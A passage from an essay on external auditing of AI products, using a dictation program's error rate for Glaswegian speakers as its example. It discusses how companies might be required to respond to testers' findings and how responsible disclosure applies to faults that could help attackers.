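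Reviewers inside a company can find such faults, but they need a way to make sure it acts on them. Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

This could be quite simple for the dictation company. Suppose an outside tester finds in March that the program gets 16% of Glaswegians' words wrong. The company would have 30 days to publish a reply promising a fix by a certain date, disputing the result or explaining why it won't fix the problem. In October the tester would measure the error rate again with new recordings and publish it beside the company's reply. The fix would no longer depend on a new manager remembering one of 140 planned improvements.

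A company should be able to refuse to fix what a tester finds, because some findings are wrong and some repairs cost more than they are worth. A law that required it to fix everything would also give it more reason to keep testers out. It would have less reason if it only had to respond to the findings, though a company that expected bad results might still prefer not to know. So the decision to allow a test probably can't be left to the company alone.

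Publishing a reply straight away could also be dangerous if the fault is a way to get a model to help with an attack. Computer security researchers have long handled this by telling the company privately, giving it a fixed time to fix the fault, and publishing afterwards whether or not it has. Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed from that practice when they sent their paper to the companies seven weeks before the names became public.
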